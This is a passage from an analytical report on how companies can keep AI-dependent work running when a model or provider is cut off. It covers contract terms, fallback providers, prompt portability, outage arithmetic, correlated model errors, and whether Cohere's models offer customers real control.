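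To get even this much, the customer would first have to spend 45 days trying to settle the dispute informally and then go to arbitration, in San Francisco for most customers or Dublin for those in Europe. It couldn't join a class action with others who had lost access to the same model. If it had bought the assistant from a software company, it would have no claim under Anthropic's terms and would depend on whatever that company had promised. These terms may be part of the reason Legion, a direct customer, sued the government rather than Anthropic.

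An ordinary outage is not much better for the customer. Anthropic supplies its services "as available" and doesn't promise uninterrupted service. Its Commercial Terms don't include service credits, the partial refunds that some cloud companies give when uptime falls below a promised level. Customers who pay per request at least aren't charged for requests they couldn't make.

Anthropic does promise to defend customers against claims that their paid use of Claude, or its output, infringes intellectual property, and the limit on damages doesn't apply to that promise. Pelosi gave this kind of indemnity as a reason to choose closed models, and it could be worth millions to a company sued over copyright.

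Suppliers commonly reserve the right to suspend service at their own discretion. ConductAtlas counts related provisions on 263 of the 352 online platforms it follows, though its category is loose enough to include the dating app Tinder's right to discontinue features. Large customers may be able to negotiate better terms. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns investors that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to demand extra contractual protections. A promise of longer notice would be valuable, but service credits would help much less because they are normally a percentage of the bill, which is tiny for the recruiting assistant.

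## How can a company keep working when a model disappears?

In June 2026, a company that lost access to Fable 5 could usually keep working by changing the model name in its software, because Anthropic's older models kept running. That change would not have helped if the order had covered every Claude model, or if Anthropic had closed the company's account. To keep working in either case, a company needs a second provider, a model on its own computers, or staff who can do the work themselves.

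A second provider costs money every year, and for a job like the recruiting assistant's, it can easily cost more than the interruption it prevents.

### Four ways to carry on

A fallback is a second model, tested in advance, that takes over when the first is unavailable. The easiest one to set up is an older model from the same provider, because the company already has the account, contract and security approval. But the older model depends on the same provider and much of the same equipment, so the two can fail together, as Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 did on 24 August.

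A second provider covers that case, and also a suspended account or a cancelled contract, but only if teams can switch to it. Many companies think they already have this protection. Patience (2026), in *The US Just Switched Off Anthropic's Frontier Model*, cites a survey by his own research firm, Futurum, in which organisations used models from 3.3 providers on average. But if an organisation's programmers use Claude and its marketing team uses ChatGPT, neither team has a fallback until somebody connects its tools to the other provider and checks the results.

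Two American providers are also subject to orders from the same government. Patience writes that if Anthropic is right that the order's standard would halt new releases everywhere, the risk "is not solved by switching providers". If a future order covers only foreign nationals, and Anthropic can by then identify them, a company may need a fallback for only some of its staff. The law firm Steptoe warned that global firms might have to base access to tools on citizenship instead of role, which would raise questions about discrimination.

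An open-weight model in private deployment keeps running in all of these cases because, as Patience notes, nobody can take back the weights once a company has them. The company has to buy or rent the machines, secure them, and replace the model when it falls too far behind, and Patience accepts that many enterprises can't easily take on this work. A cheaper option is to use an open-weight model through a hosting company. The host can still cut the customer off, but another host can offer the same model, so the customer can switch without testing a new one.

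The last arrangement is a manual procedure. In its advice on the suspension, the research firm Gartner told clients that work may have to "fail back" to humans instead of moving to a lesser model if it depends on the newest model's ability. Manual work is also a good option for some ordinary jobs. If a recruiter spends five minutes on each CV, four hundred CVs a week take about 33 hours, nearly one full-time job. A company that has halved its recruiting team may not have those hours to spare, but it can hire a temporary worker or read only the applications for urgent vacancies. A telephone service that answers hundreds of callers at once cannot switch to manual work in this way.

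| Arrangement | One model withdrawn, as in June 2026 | Whole provider down, or account closed | US order covering every hosted American model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, same provider | Work continues | Work stops | Work stops |
| Second provider | Work continues | Work continues | Work continues only if the second provider is beyond the order's reach |
| Open-weight model, private deployment | Work continues | Work continues | Work continues |
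| Manual procedure | Work continues slowly | Work continues slowly | Work continues slowly |

### Making the switch

Suppose the recruiting assistant's model becomes unavailable. If the programmers wrote the provider's address, the model's name and the provider's message format directly into the assistant, they have to find and change all of it. To avoid this, many companies have their applications send requests through a gateway, a program that forwards each request to the model specified in its settings. TrueFoundry, which sells one, advertises a single connection to more than 1,000 models, so that switching is "a matter of changing the model name". That changes the connection, but the company still needs a new model that can do the assistant's job.

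GitLab, which makes tools for programmers, publishes the instructions its engineers follow to change models. In GitLab's *AI Gateway*, engineers normally change a model by editing the software and releasing it again, which takes 30 to 60 minutes. In an emergency, an engineer changes a stored setting that overrides the usual choice of model, then re-runs the latest release so that the gateway reads the new setting, which takes two to five minutes in all. The instructions warn against re-running an older release by mistake, because that could undo recent security fixes. After the incident, the engineer removes the override.

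The procedure is good, but its worked example moves Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Google's cloud to Amazon's. That helps when Google's cloud has a fault, but it would not have helped with Fable 5 in June, because Amazon's customers lost the model too. The same engineers could put another company's model in the setting, provided they had tested it.

A person has to notice the problem before following these steps, so some companies automate the switch. Salesforce, a business software company, says it does this in Agentforce, its product for building AI agents. If at least 40% of requests to OpenAI fail within 60 seconds, Agentforce stops retrying and sends everything to the equivalent model on Microsoft's Azure cloud. After 20 minutes, it switches back if OpenAI has recovered. Switching has its own drawbacks, and a system that changed models after every failed request would switch constantly. As first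 described, Salesforce's design covered only OpenAI's models on two hosts, with Anthropic and Google to follow, so it had the same gap as GitLab's example.

Like uptime monitoring, a trigger of this kind misses a model that answers promptly and badly.

The fallback must also be able to handle the load. In *ContinuityBench*, Pandey and Singh (2026) ran 100 simulated conversations at once and cut off the main provider. The fallback received too many requests and rejected some, and the software's retries at fixed intervals kept it over its limit until the whole system failed. Waiting longer after each rejection, by a partly random amount, prevents this by spreading out the retries. A company should also check its second account's limit on requests per minute, which may be low if the account has only been used for tests.

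Pandey and Singh mainly tested whether a conversation survives a switch to another model. In 750 simulated failures, their system passed the whole conversation to the new model, which then recalled an earlier fact 99.2% of the time. A system that forwarded only the last message scored close to zero, but the comparison is less impressive because that system discards the history by design. Pandey and Singh call this standard practice, but they also report that LiteLLM, a popular gateway, forwards "the identical request", and in the common message format each request already contains the full conversation. Both work for Metriqual, which sells a gateway that keeps the history. Their warning is still useful for applications that leave the history on the provider's computers. Losing the history wouldn't affect the recruiting assistant, which handles each CV as a separate request, but a manager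 halfway through a coaching session would have to start again.

### Will the same instructions work on another model?

The recruiting assistant sends each CV to the model with a prompt, which is a set of written instructions. Programmers usually spend weeks adjusting a prompt until one particular model follows it well. They may also let the model make tool calls, which are structured requests for the company's software to do something, such as fetch the job description from a database. Providers use different formats for prompts and tool calls. A gateway can convert the formats, but the second model may still interpret the instructions differently.

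In *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models*, Venkataraman, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied this at Amazon with 128,000 product listings. The models had to extract facts such as a laptop's screen size and return them in a fixed format. The researchers found that instructions about meaning carried over reliably, while rules about output format and provider-specific conventions often needed new wording. In the recruiting assistant, "list every job with its dates" would probably work on any good model. The requirement to return exactly six named fields is more likely to fail, because the software that reads the answer may reject it if the new model adds a sentence before the fields.

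In Amazon's tests, models scored only slightly lower with the old prompt than with an adapted one. The tests used the F1 score, which combines how many of a model's answers are right with how many of the right answers it finds. With text only, Amazon's own Nova Lite model scored 75.05% with the old prompt and 76.50% with an adapted one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 77.70% to 78.26%, but its cost per request roughly tripled. Writing a prompt for a new model by hand took about 60 person-days, while the researchers' automated method took two days of human work and between one and six days to finish. For an online shop with millions of products, a gain of one or two points may be worth 60 days of work, but an employer that needs summaries for three weeks should probably reuse the old prompt and fix only the format.

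Other research found much larger losses. In *PromptBridge*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe the problem as "both common and severe". They compared prompts reused unchanged with prompts adapted by their own tool. With OpenAI's o3 as the new model, the adapted prompts did 27.39% better on SWE-Bench, a test of repairing real software, and 39.44% better on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks. The researchers had a tool to promote, but there is also good reason to expect larger losses on these tasks, because they take many steps and an early misunderstanding can ruin the later ones.

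Three studies from 2026 took prompts that researchers had optimised for one model and tried them on others:

- *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) used four models and four kinds of programming problem. A model gained 3.5 percentage points on average from advice based on its own earlier work, but only 1.3 points from another model's advice.
- *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) used 400 questions about whether one statement follows from another. A prompt optimised for a different model lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average, compared with the model's ordinary prompt.
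- *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) used chess puzzles. One model's prompt helped all seven of the others. The prompt that had helped its own model most, Google's Flash Lite, made five of the others worse.

The chess result suggests that a company that wants a fallback should prefer plain instructions, even if they work slightly less well on its main model. A prompt full of tricks that suit one model is unreliable in an emergency, when the company has to switch to another.

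Models also differ in how well they keep to rules. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) measured how often agents built on three open-weight models complied after being put under pressure. The rates ranged from 93.8% to 97.1%, so swapping models changed compliance by at most 3.3 points. If one of the assistant's rules is never to mention a candidate's age, an extra three breaches in every hundred summaries could be a legal problem.

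### Checking the fallback before it is needed

An employer needs its own test set to check whether a particular model summarises its CVs properly, because general research can't show this. The set consists of old CVs, each with a list of what a good summary must contain. The employer runs the set through the fallback model, and repeats the test whenever the main model, the fallback or the prompt changes.

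The set has to be large enough to catch uncommon mistakes. Suppose the fallback leaves out part-time work in 2% of summaries. The chance of seeing this at least once in *n* CVs is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is about 64% for 50 CVs and 98% for 200, so 200 is a reasonable number. Preparing them might take one person a week, and the company can reuse them for every later model.

An employer should not rely on the main model to grade the fallback's summaries. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used one model to judge others and found that it systematically overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake. The effect was stronger for models from the same company. A fallback is usually weaker than the main model, so the main model is likely to overrate its summaries. People should decide what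 the right answers are, though software can then check for them.

A test set doesn't show whether a company can actually switch models. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, recommends temporarily removing the main model from a workflow. Employees should then be able to finish the same task without asking for new access, rebuilding their prompts or waiting for an engineer. A company might find that its password for the second provider has expired, or that the only person who can approve the change is on holiday. Running this drill twice a year seems enough for the recruiting assistant, with an extra one after any large change.

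Even a tested chain can fail. In *My AI Agent's $20 Fallback Mechanism* (2026), Pawel Jozefiak, a developer who runs an AI agent overnight, described a morning when his own mistake caused the main model, the same provider's other models and the second provider to fail. The agent queued the task and completed it at the next attempt. If the recruiting assistant can hold CVs until the afternoon, the company can wait out most outages without a second model.

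### What does not carry over

When a provider fine-tunes a closed model, training it further on a company's examples, it keeps the resulting weights, and another provider can't load them. The company can train a second model on the same examples only if it kept a copy. Some systems also use "soft prompts", strings of numbers that software learns for one model and uses in place of written words. Zhao, Gao and colleagues note in *Don’t Start Over* that soft prompts become obsolete when the model changes and normally need costly retraining. They propose an adapter that converts them, which is cheaper but must be ready before the original model disappears.

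Other losses are easier to overlook. Documents or conversations stored with the first provider may be out of reach when its service is down. The second provider may not have an equivalent for built-in features such as web search or reading scanned pages. Its safety filters may also differ, blocking a security researcher's CV that the first model summarised. The legal terms change as well, including the indemnity that Pelosi mentioned and any promise not to keep candidates' data. An employer that waits until the emergency to check those terms may find that it isn't allowed to use the fallback.

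### How often would both services be down?

Two services that each fail occasionally should rarely fail at the same time. Suppose, for illustration, that each is up 99.5% of the time, close to what Anthropic reported for its API this summer. This assumed rate covers ordinary faults, not government orders.

A year has 8,760 hours, so one service is down for 0.005 × 8,760 = 43.8 hours. If the two fail independently, both are down 0.005 × 0.005 = 0.0025% of the time, or about 13 minutes a year.

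Independence is a strong assumption. Engineers use the term common-cause failure for one event that disables both the main system and its backup. Let *u* be the share of time each service is down, and *s* the share of that downtime that comes from a cause common to both. Then

share of time both are down = *su* + ((1 − *s*)*u*)²

The first part is the shared downtime, when both are down together. The second part is the chance that their separate faults overlap. With *u* = 0.005 and *s* = 0.1, the first part gives 4.38 hours a year and the second about 11 minutes, so both are down together for about 4.6 hours a year. When a tenth of the downtime has a shared cause, both are down about twenty times as long as they would be if none of it did.

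The second provider still removes almost 90% of the downtime. A third provider that depends on the same things would remove almost none of the remaining 4.6 hours, because nearly all of that downtime comes from the shared cause. Removing that cause would help much more.

The formula also assumes that switching is instant. If the 43.8 hours consist of forty outages, and somebody needs 15 minutes to notice each one and change the setting, the company loses ten hours a year to switching. That is more than twice the 4.6 hours, so an automatic trigger may improve the service more than a better choice of second provider. The gateway can also fail, and one that is up 99.9% of the time adds almost nine hours of downtime a year, during which neither model is reachable.

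### Shared causes in practice

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were all down at once. Walker (2026) wrote in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common but that it is unusual for all three to fail together. According to Ticong, Claude and Grok began having problems within minutes of each other, shortly after 9:25 am Eastern time, and ChatGPT followed at 10:43. Ticong calculated that the three outages overlapped for 93 minutes.

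That figure is probably too high for many users. It covers the whole period from the start of OpenAI's trouble to Claude's recovery at 12:16, but Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI put a fix in place after 34 minutes and recorded a second period of errors later. Three independent services with 99.5% uptime would all be down together for about four seconds a year, so even 34 minutes is more than five hundred years' worth. The comparison is rough, because some requests still got through and because the providers are all more likely to have faults on busy weekday mornings than at night, which makes them more likely to fail together.

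Nobody has confirmed a common cause for the outages. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, blamed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Anthropic rents computing power from SpaceX and blamed an unspecified infrastructure problem, so Claude may well have failed for the same reason as Grok. OpenAI blamed a routing error, so the timing of its outage could easily have been a coincidence. If the Memphis outage did bring down Claude, a company that used Grok as its fallback for Claude was relying on the same computing centre for part of its work, despite having two contracts.

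Customers often can't see these connections. In November 2025, a faulty database query at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, took down ChatGPT and large parts of the internet for a few hours. The journalist Richard Lawler reported in *Cloudflare explains Tuesday’s outage that temporarily took down ChatGPT* that the query was in a system for limiting automated visitors, and that Cloudflare called the outage its worst since 2019. A customer choosing between AI models would have been unlikely to ask which company filters the providers' web traffic.

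Some of the problems that could cut off both models at once come from the customer's own choices. A company that buys both Claude and an open-weight model through Amazon's cloud could lose access to both if a billing dispute closed its account. It may also use one gateway or login system for both. These problems are usually the easiest to fix, for instance by writing down a way to reach the second model without the gateway.

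The largest shared cause of outages may be a common government. If an order like the one in June covered two American providers for as long, a customer of both would lose about 440 hours, as much as it would lose in 95 years of the ordinary overlaps calculated above. Adding more American providers would not help, so a company that worries most about US government orders needs model weights on its own machines, a provider outside American control, or the manual procedure.

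### Do different models make the same mistakes?

A second model may keep running during an outage but repeat the first one's errors. Kim and colleagues measured how often models make the same mistakes, using existing answers from 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. In another set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% for guessing. Models from the same company agreed more, but accurate models made similar mistakes even when from different companies.

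They also had 20 models rate how well 60 CVs fitted 30 job descriptions, and compared some of the ratings with their own. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the differences from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65, where 1 would mean that the two models always erred together. The researchers then simulated 20 employers with the same vacancy. Each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of candidates. About 20% of candidates got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the employers had chosen at random. Some of those candidates were presumably unsuitable, so not all of the difference is due to error. But it suggests that a good applicant whom one model underrates can't rely on another model to rate them more accurately.

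Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, looked at much newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On a mathematics test, all 67 models, from 21 providers, failed the same 17 of 330 problems (5.2%). A calculation based on how often pairs of models fail together predicted 2.3%. The exact rate is uncertain with only 17 such problems (Chen gives a range of 3.0% to 8.1%), but as in the availability arithmetic, measuring models two at a time understates how often all of them fail. Choosing a different provider helped only a little. On a mixed set of questions, errors correlated at 0.53 between models from the same provider and 0.46 between models from different providers.

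This similarity mostly makes it easier to keep working, because an employer switching models wants the replacement to produce much the same summaries as the original. It becomes a problem when a company buys a second model for continuity and also treats it as an independent check on the first. If both models undervalue a career break, their agreement is poor evidence that the candidate is weak.

### When is a second provider worth the money?

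A company that adds a provider must pay for testing, drills, and another security and legal review. If it splits its usage, it may lose the first provider's volume discount. The second model may also be worse at the job. These drawbacks are largely the same whether or not an emergency ever comes.

A fallback can cost very little. Jozefiak's costs $20 a quarter, because he needs nobody's approval and does the testing himself. A bank might spend more than that on approval alone.

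A second provider pays for itself if it costs less per year than the loss it is expected to prevent. That loss is the expected number of cut-offs per year, times the loss from each, times the share of that loss the fallback would avoid. The table uses invented figures to compare the recruiting assistant with a service that answers customer phone calls.

| | Recruiting assistant | Telephone service |
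|---|---|---|
| Testing, drills and reviews, per year | $8,000 | $40,000 |
| Lost volume discount, per year | $0 | $20,000 |
| Loss from three weeks without the provider | $4,000 | $300,000 |
| Share of the loss the fallback prevents | 100% | 80% |
| Cut-offs needed to break even | Two a year | One every four years |

The $4,000 is the cost of a temporary worker who reads CVs for 100 hours at $40 an hour. On these numbers, the employer shouldn't buy a second provider even if it expects a three-week cut-off every year, because the temporary worker is cheaper. But if vacancies stay open and the company loses, say, another $50,000 of business, one cut-off about every seven years is enough to justify the fallback. The result therefore depends much more on whether people can take over the work than on the price of the AI.

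The fallback also helps the telephone service during ordinary outages. If the service operates 40 hours a week, about ten of the 43.8 hours of yearly downtime fall in working hours. At a loss of $20,000 per eight-hour day, a fallback that again prevents 80% of the loss saves about $21,000 a year. The second provider then breaks even if a long cut-off happens about once every six years, or about once every twelve years if the company keeps its discount by sending all normal traffic to the main provider. But a fallback that never handles real customers is more likely to be out of date when it is needed, so sending it a small part of the daily traffic may be worth losing some of the discount.

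Nobody has good data on how often a company should expect to lose a whole provider for weeks. The June suspension isn't an example, because Anthropic's older models stayed available. On these figures, a company that thinks a long cut-off happens once in twenty years shouldn't buy the second provider. A company that has just sold a majority stake to a Chinese investor should already have one, because it is more likely to be cut off.

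Steptoe drew the "obvious lesson" from June that nothing critical should depend on a single tool or model. This is nearly always right for models, since an older one is so easy to add, but it is too strong for providers. One provider is the sensible choice when the work can wait or people can take it over, when a second provider would fail for the same reasons as the first, or when a small company would have to neglect its main system to maintain a spare. A company with one provider should still keep its test CVs and fine-tuning examples on its own computers, so that it can start moving the same day if it has to.

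## Would buying from Cohere give customers the off switch?

Buying from Cohere gives a customer the off switch only if the customer runs the model on computers it controls and may keep the weights when the contract ends. Moving to Cohere's hosted service replaces an American provider with a Canadian one, which might help against another order like the one in June, but someone else can still turn the model off. A customer that runs the model itself could get much the same protection from another developer's open-weight model.

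### What Cohere gains from the warning

Cohere competes with Anthropic for business customers, and the suspension was good publicity for Cohere. On 15 June, three days after the order, its chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, told Bloomberg about a "huge number of inbounds". Riehl reports that some came from businesses that wanted to add suppliers of models and of the software that manages them, and others from governments outside the United States and China that were worried about losing access. Augure, another Toronto AI company, also reported a large increase in enquiries.

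Schwarz Digits' *Cohere and Aleph Alpha to Form Global AI Powerhouse*, the April announcement of Cohere's German merger, cites a McKinsey estimate that sovereign AI accounts for nearly $600 billion of a future market of more than $1 trillion a year.

Cohere was already selling more outside the United States before June. BetaKit's *Canada’s AI champion Cohere is standing up the load-bearing walls* (2026) reports Gomez as saying that American customers supplied about 80% of revenue last year and less than half by early 2026, while the business more than doubled. If so, revenue from elsewhere grew more than fivefold, from about 20% of last year's total to more than 100% of it. The figures are Gomez's own, but they are better evidence of demand than enquiries are, because these customers paid, and the suspension can't have caused the growth because it came later.

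Cohere has a commercial interest in Pelosi's claim, which is a reason to check it. A customer can check most of it by finding out where the model's weights are stored and who is allowed to use them.

### Who could stop a Cohere model?

Gomez said at Davos in January that Cohere cannot observe the data flowing through its models or shut them off. This is believable when customers run the models on their own machines, but it can't be true of Cohere's hosted service. Requests to that service go to computers that Cohere runs or rents, and Cohere could close a customer's account just as Anthropic could.

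| How the customer gets the model | Who could stop it | What the customer loses if Cohere ends supply |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted by Cohere | Cohere, its computing supplier, or a government with power over either | The model, immediately |
| Closed model in private deployment | The customer, and possibly Cohere through the licence | Updates, support, and perhaps the right to keep using the model |
| Open-weight model at another hosting company | The hosting company | Future versions; the current one stays available |
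| Open-weight model on the customer's machines | The customer | Future versions and paid support |

Courts and regulators with power over the customer could order it to stop in any of these cases.

Cohere also sells Model Vault, which is harder to place in the table. BetaKit describes it as a walled-off set of GPUs, the chips that run AI models, inside the customer's environment. But Cohere lists Model Vault separately from its private deployments and advertises its "Saas simplicity". SaaS (software as a service) usually means the supplier runs the software. Isolation keeps other customers' work off the machines but doesn't determine who can switch them off, so a buyer should ask who has the administrator's password.

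For a closed model in private deployment, much depends on the contract. A licence may last only a few years, after which the customer has to delete the weights or pay whatever Cohere asks. Some business software also contacts its supplier periodically to confirm that the licence is valid, and stops working if it gets no reply. If a recruiting assistant were built that way, Cohere could stop it even on the employer's own servers. The employer should ask for a written right to keep using the last version it received. It can also disconnect the machine from the internet and see whether the assistant still produces summaries, though a short test could miss a licence check that runs only once a month.

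An open-weight model largely avoids these problems. In May 2026 Cohere released Command A+. *Cohere bets open sourcing AI models will help drive growth* (Hemmadi, 2026) describes it as the company's most capable model yet and its first fully open-source one, which anyone can download, use and modify for free. A business that has downloaded Command A+ can keep using it even if Cohere goes bankrupt or stops publishing weights. Older Cohere models probably have stricter terms, so a business should check the licence for the exact version it plans to use.

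A company may still depend on Cohere for the software around the model. Cohere gives Command A+ away and makes money from installation, search tools, connectors to other systems, and North, its workplace platform. Suppose the recruiting assistant runs on a downloaded copy of Command A+ but uses a Cohere connector to fetch CVs from the personnel database. If Cohere stops maintaining the connector and the database supplier changes its format, the model will still run but receive no CVs. Writing a new connector is much easier than training a new model, but the company would need an engineer who could spend a few days or weeks on it.

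Ending support also causes slower damage. A model that nobody updates won't recognise a professional qualification introduced after its training, and nobody fixes security holes in the surrounding software. The customer still controls when the model is switched off, but may want to switch it off in a few years because of these problems.

Customers would also have to pay for the machines. BetaKit reports that Cohere's Command A models run on just two GPUs, which is modest for a large language model. If a suitable computer costs $60,000 and lasts four years, it costs $15,000 a year before electricity and staff. The recruiting assistant's summaries cost about $200 a year from a hosted model, and a temporary worker could cover a three-week interruption for $4,000. Buying the computer for this job alone wouldn't make sense, but a bank that can run fifty applications on it might easily find private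 deployment worthwhile.

### Chips and data centres

"We have no external dependencies other than chips," Gomez said at Davos. Most advanced AI chips come from Nvidia, and the US government controls their export. According to Fortune (2026), Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment argued in January that advanced economies other than the United States and China depend for computing power on supply chains that those two countries largely control. Canada is one of these economies, and Cohere doesn't remove that dependence by building its own models.

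An export ban on chips wouldn't normally stop a customer's existing machines. It would hurt Cohere more, because the company needs new chips to train better models and serve more hosted customers, and a long ban could leave it selling an ageing product. There is no sign that Washington plans such a ban, and its November chip rule is aimed mainly at Chinese companies.

"Other than chips" also leaves out the company that runs Cohere's data centre. The Government of Canada (2025) committed up to C$240 million to a C$725 million Cohere project for computing capacity in Canada. In the Walrus magazine article *Cohere Is Canada's Biggest AI Hope. Why Is It So American?*, Sobowale (2025) reported that Cohere planned to use the money to work with CoreWeave, an American company, on a data centre in Cambridge, Ontario. Geoff Gordon, who runs the Calgary cloud company Denvr Dataworks, called it "just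 ridiculous" that the federal money would go to a US firm. His company might have wanted the contract, so he has an interest too.

Frosst answered that he hoped Canadian companies would someday offer the same kind of infrastructure. This reasonably explains why Cohere chose CoreWeave. Sobowale names two Canadian alternatives, ThinkOn and Cerio, but says neither uses the same technology, and the government's funding didn't require a Canadian supplier. But with that answer Frosst also concedes the critics' point, since an American company operates computers that Canada paid for in the name of sovereignty.

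The effect on customers depends on what Cohere does in Cambridge. If it only trains models there, losing CoreWeave would delay the next version. If it also serves hosted customers from there, a US order to CoreWeave, or a dispute between the two companies, could stop the recruiting assistant even though Cohere and the building are both in Canada.

CoreWeave also supplies OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta. A company that uses OpenAI and keeps Cohere's hosted service as its fallback may therefore depend partly on the same American infrastructure company for both. It could ask Cohere for a host that doesn't involve CoreWeave. The telecommunications company Bell offers Cohere's technology to its customers in Canada, and the German software company SAP offers North on its Sovereign Cloud in Europe.

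### Who owns Cohere?

Nvidia, Cohere's chip supplier, is also a shareholder and is taking part in the company's current funding round. Schwarz Group, the German retail company that owns Lidl, leads the round, in which Cohere hopes to raise up to C$7 billion. *AI company Cohere valued at $35.7B as Canada's government takes a stake* (McIntyre, 2026) puts the valuation at C$35.7 billion. The investor-data company Sacra cautions that Cohere announced only an initial close on 29 October, without disclosing the amount, so neither figure is final.

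The Canadian government is investing up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere. At the reported valuation, this would buy roughly 4% of the company, too little to control it unless the agreement gives Ottawa special rights. Scott (2026) reports in *Why Canada’s Cohere stake has struck a nerve* that venture capitalists are still asking what control the deal gives the government and what milestones Cohere has to meet. McIntyre (2026) reports in *Conservatives challenge Ottawa to justify its $1.6B Cohere investment* that the opposition Conservatives want the terms published.

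The investment also complicates Cohere's case against American providers. In October 2025 Frosst cited growing ties between the US government and US technology firms as a reason for caution, and gave the Trump administration's deal for 10% of the chipmaker Intel as an example. A year later the Canadian government took a stake in Cohere. It may well be a more restrained shareholder, and a Canadian customer may welcome its involvement. But a South Korean ministry that uses Cohere's hosted service now has to consider the Canadian government's interests, much as a Canadian company considers the US government's. Cohere's ownership matters far less to the ministry if it runs the model on its own machines.

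### What Cohere promised about staying Canadian

Cohere is also merging with Aleph Alpha, a German AI company. The two announced the plan on 24 April and signed an agreement on 16 September. In practice Cohere is buying the smaller firm. Tech.eu's *Aleph Alpha to be acquired by Cohere* (2026) cites German press reports that Cohere's shareholders will get around 90% of the combined company and Aleph Alpha's around 10%.

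In September the deal still needed regulatory approval, and the companies expected it to close before the end of the year (Riehl, 2026, *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*). By 29 October Cohere was "in the final steps" of the purchase (McLauchlan, 2026, *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere*). There appears to be no public announcement since then that the deal has closed.

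The promises about Canadian control have varied. In April the plan was for the company to remain majority Canadian-controlled and keep its intellectual property in Canada, according to HRD Canada's *Canadian AI developer Cohere to form ‘global AI powerhouse’ through merger*. It would have its global headquarters in Toronto and a European one in Germany. By September the plan was for two headquarters, in Toronto and Berlin. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026) lists the commitments that accompany Ottawa's money. They include Canadian incorporation and a Canadian headquarters, at least 1,000 new technical jobs by 2030, and at least C$1.7 billion of additional computing infrastructure in Canada, but not majority Canadian control.

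Cohere may still intend to keep the April promise, and the unpublished investment terms may require it to. But incorporation and a headquarters in Toronto are much weaker protection, because a company can have both while foreign shareholders choose its board. In September Cohere (2026) promised "unique governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty". Customers of the hosted service should find out whether these safeguards would prevent a future owner from cutting them off.

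Schwarz Group will have several kinds of influence over the combined company. It is a major shareholder in Aleph Alpha, has committed €500 million to Cohere's funding round, and plans to offer the companies' AI on its cloud, STACKIT. A German employer that buys the service through STACKIT would no longer rely on American providers, but it would depend heavily on Schwarz. Employers that compete with Lidl, which Schwarz owns, might prefer another host.

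### What do people mean by sovereignty?

Arthur Mensch, who runs Cohere's French rival Mistral, talked about a switch before Pelosi did. In 2025 he told The Logic, a Canadian business publication, that customers "need to have the 'turn off and turn on' button". Michel Richer, president of Bell AI, quotes his chief executive as saying that Bell will "never put the off switch for Canada somewhere else".

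Bell's demand is easier to meet than Pelosi's, though the two sound alike. Richer wants nobody in a foreign jurisdiction to see the data or decide what runs. A Canadian employer could meet this standard with a hosted model if Canadian companies ran both the model and the computers. The employer would still fail Pelosi's standard, because somebody else could turn off the assistant.

OpenAI sets an even lower bar for sovereignty. *Cohere and Mistral see the upside* (Hemmadi, 2025) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said sovereignty means letting countries control their citizens' data and adapt AI systems to their languages and cultures. OpenAI could offer all of this and still have to stop the service if its government ordered it to, a danger that became obvious in June and that Lehane's definition leaves out.

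| Standard | Hosted American model | Hosted Canadian model on Canadian-run computers | Model on the employer's own computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lehane: local control of data, and local adaptation | Can meet it | Can meet it | Can meet it |
| Richer: nobody abroad sees the data or decides what runs | Fails | Meets it | Meets it |
| Pelosi: only the customer can turn it off | Fails | Fails | Meets it, if the licence allows |

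The table is for a Canadian employer. For a German one, a hosted Canadian model fails Richer's standard too.

Frosst's position is looser than Pelosi's. He told BetaKit that by sovereignty he means "autonomy and agency", and that "none of that means walling yourself off". He compared it to electricity in Ontario, which gets about 55% of its power from nuclear plants. Those plants need foreign partners for parts, fuel and engineering, but decisions made in Ontario keep the power on. He also said in a talk that relying on a few outside providers creates a single point of failure (Romanska, 2026, *Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst on sovereign AI and building the future*).

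This is a sensible reply to the complaint that Cohere is too American. A country that refused every foreign component would have no AI industry, so the useful test is what happens when a foreign partner leaves. An AI model on the customer's own machines does better on that test than a nuclear plant, because it never needs refuelling. But Frosst's comparison supports private deployment much more than it supports Cohere's hosted service. If CoreWeave's computers serve Canadian customers, an American company is running part of that service.

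Sobowale's other criticism concerned Palantir, an American data company that works with the US military and immigration authorities. At a conference in 2024, a Cohere representative described building custom models for Palantir's customers. Frosst said he was unfamiliar with Palantir's work but was comfortable with any company that followed Cohere's terms of use, which forbid using its technology to create weapons. In June 2026, Cohere said it had no relationship with Palantir (McLauchlan, 2026, *Cohere says it is not working with Palantir*). The 2024 and 2026 statements are compatible if the earlier work had ended.

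The Palantir connection may affect whether a customer trusts Cohere, but it doesn't give anyone an off switch. Frosst's reply raises a different problem. If Cohere can't see what happens in a private deployment, as Gomez says, customers don't have to trust Cohere, but Cohere can't easily tell whether they are following the terms of use and has to trust them to do so.

Sobowale also discusses a copyright suit that could affect supply more. Fourteen publishers, including Condé Nast and the Toronto Star, accuse Cohere of training its models on their articles without permission. Cohere calls the case "misguided and frivolous", but in November 2025 a US court refused to dismiss it. If the publishers won and a judge restricted the models, Cohere might have to withdraw them from its hosted service. A customer with its own copy could technically keep using it but would want a lawyer's opinion first,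 so the indemnity Pelosi mentioned is worth reading closely.

### Is Cohere's model good enough?

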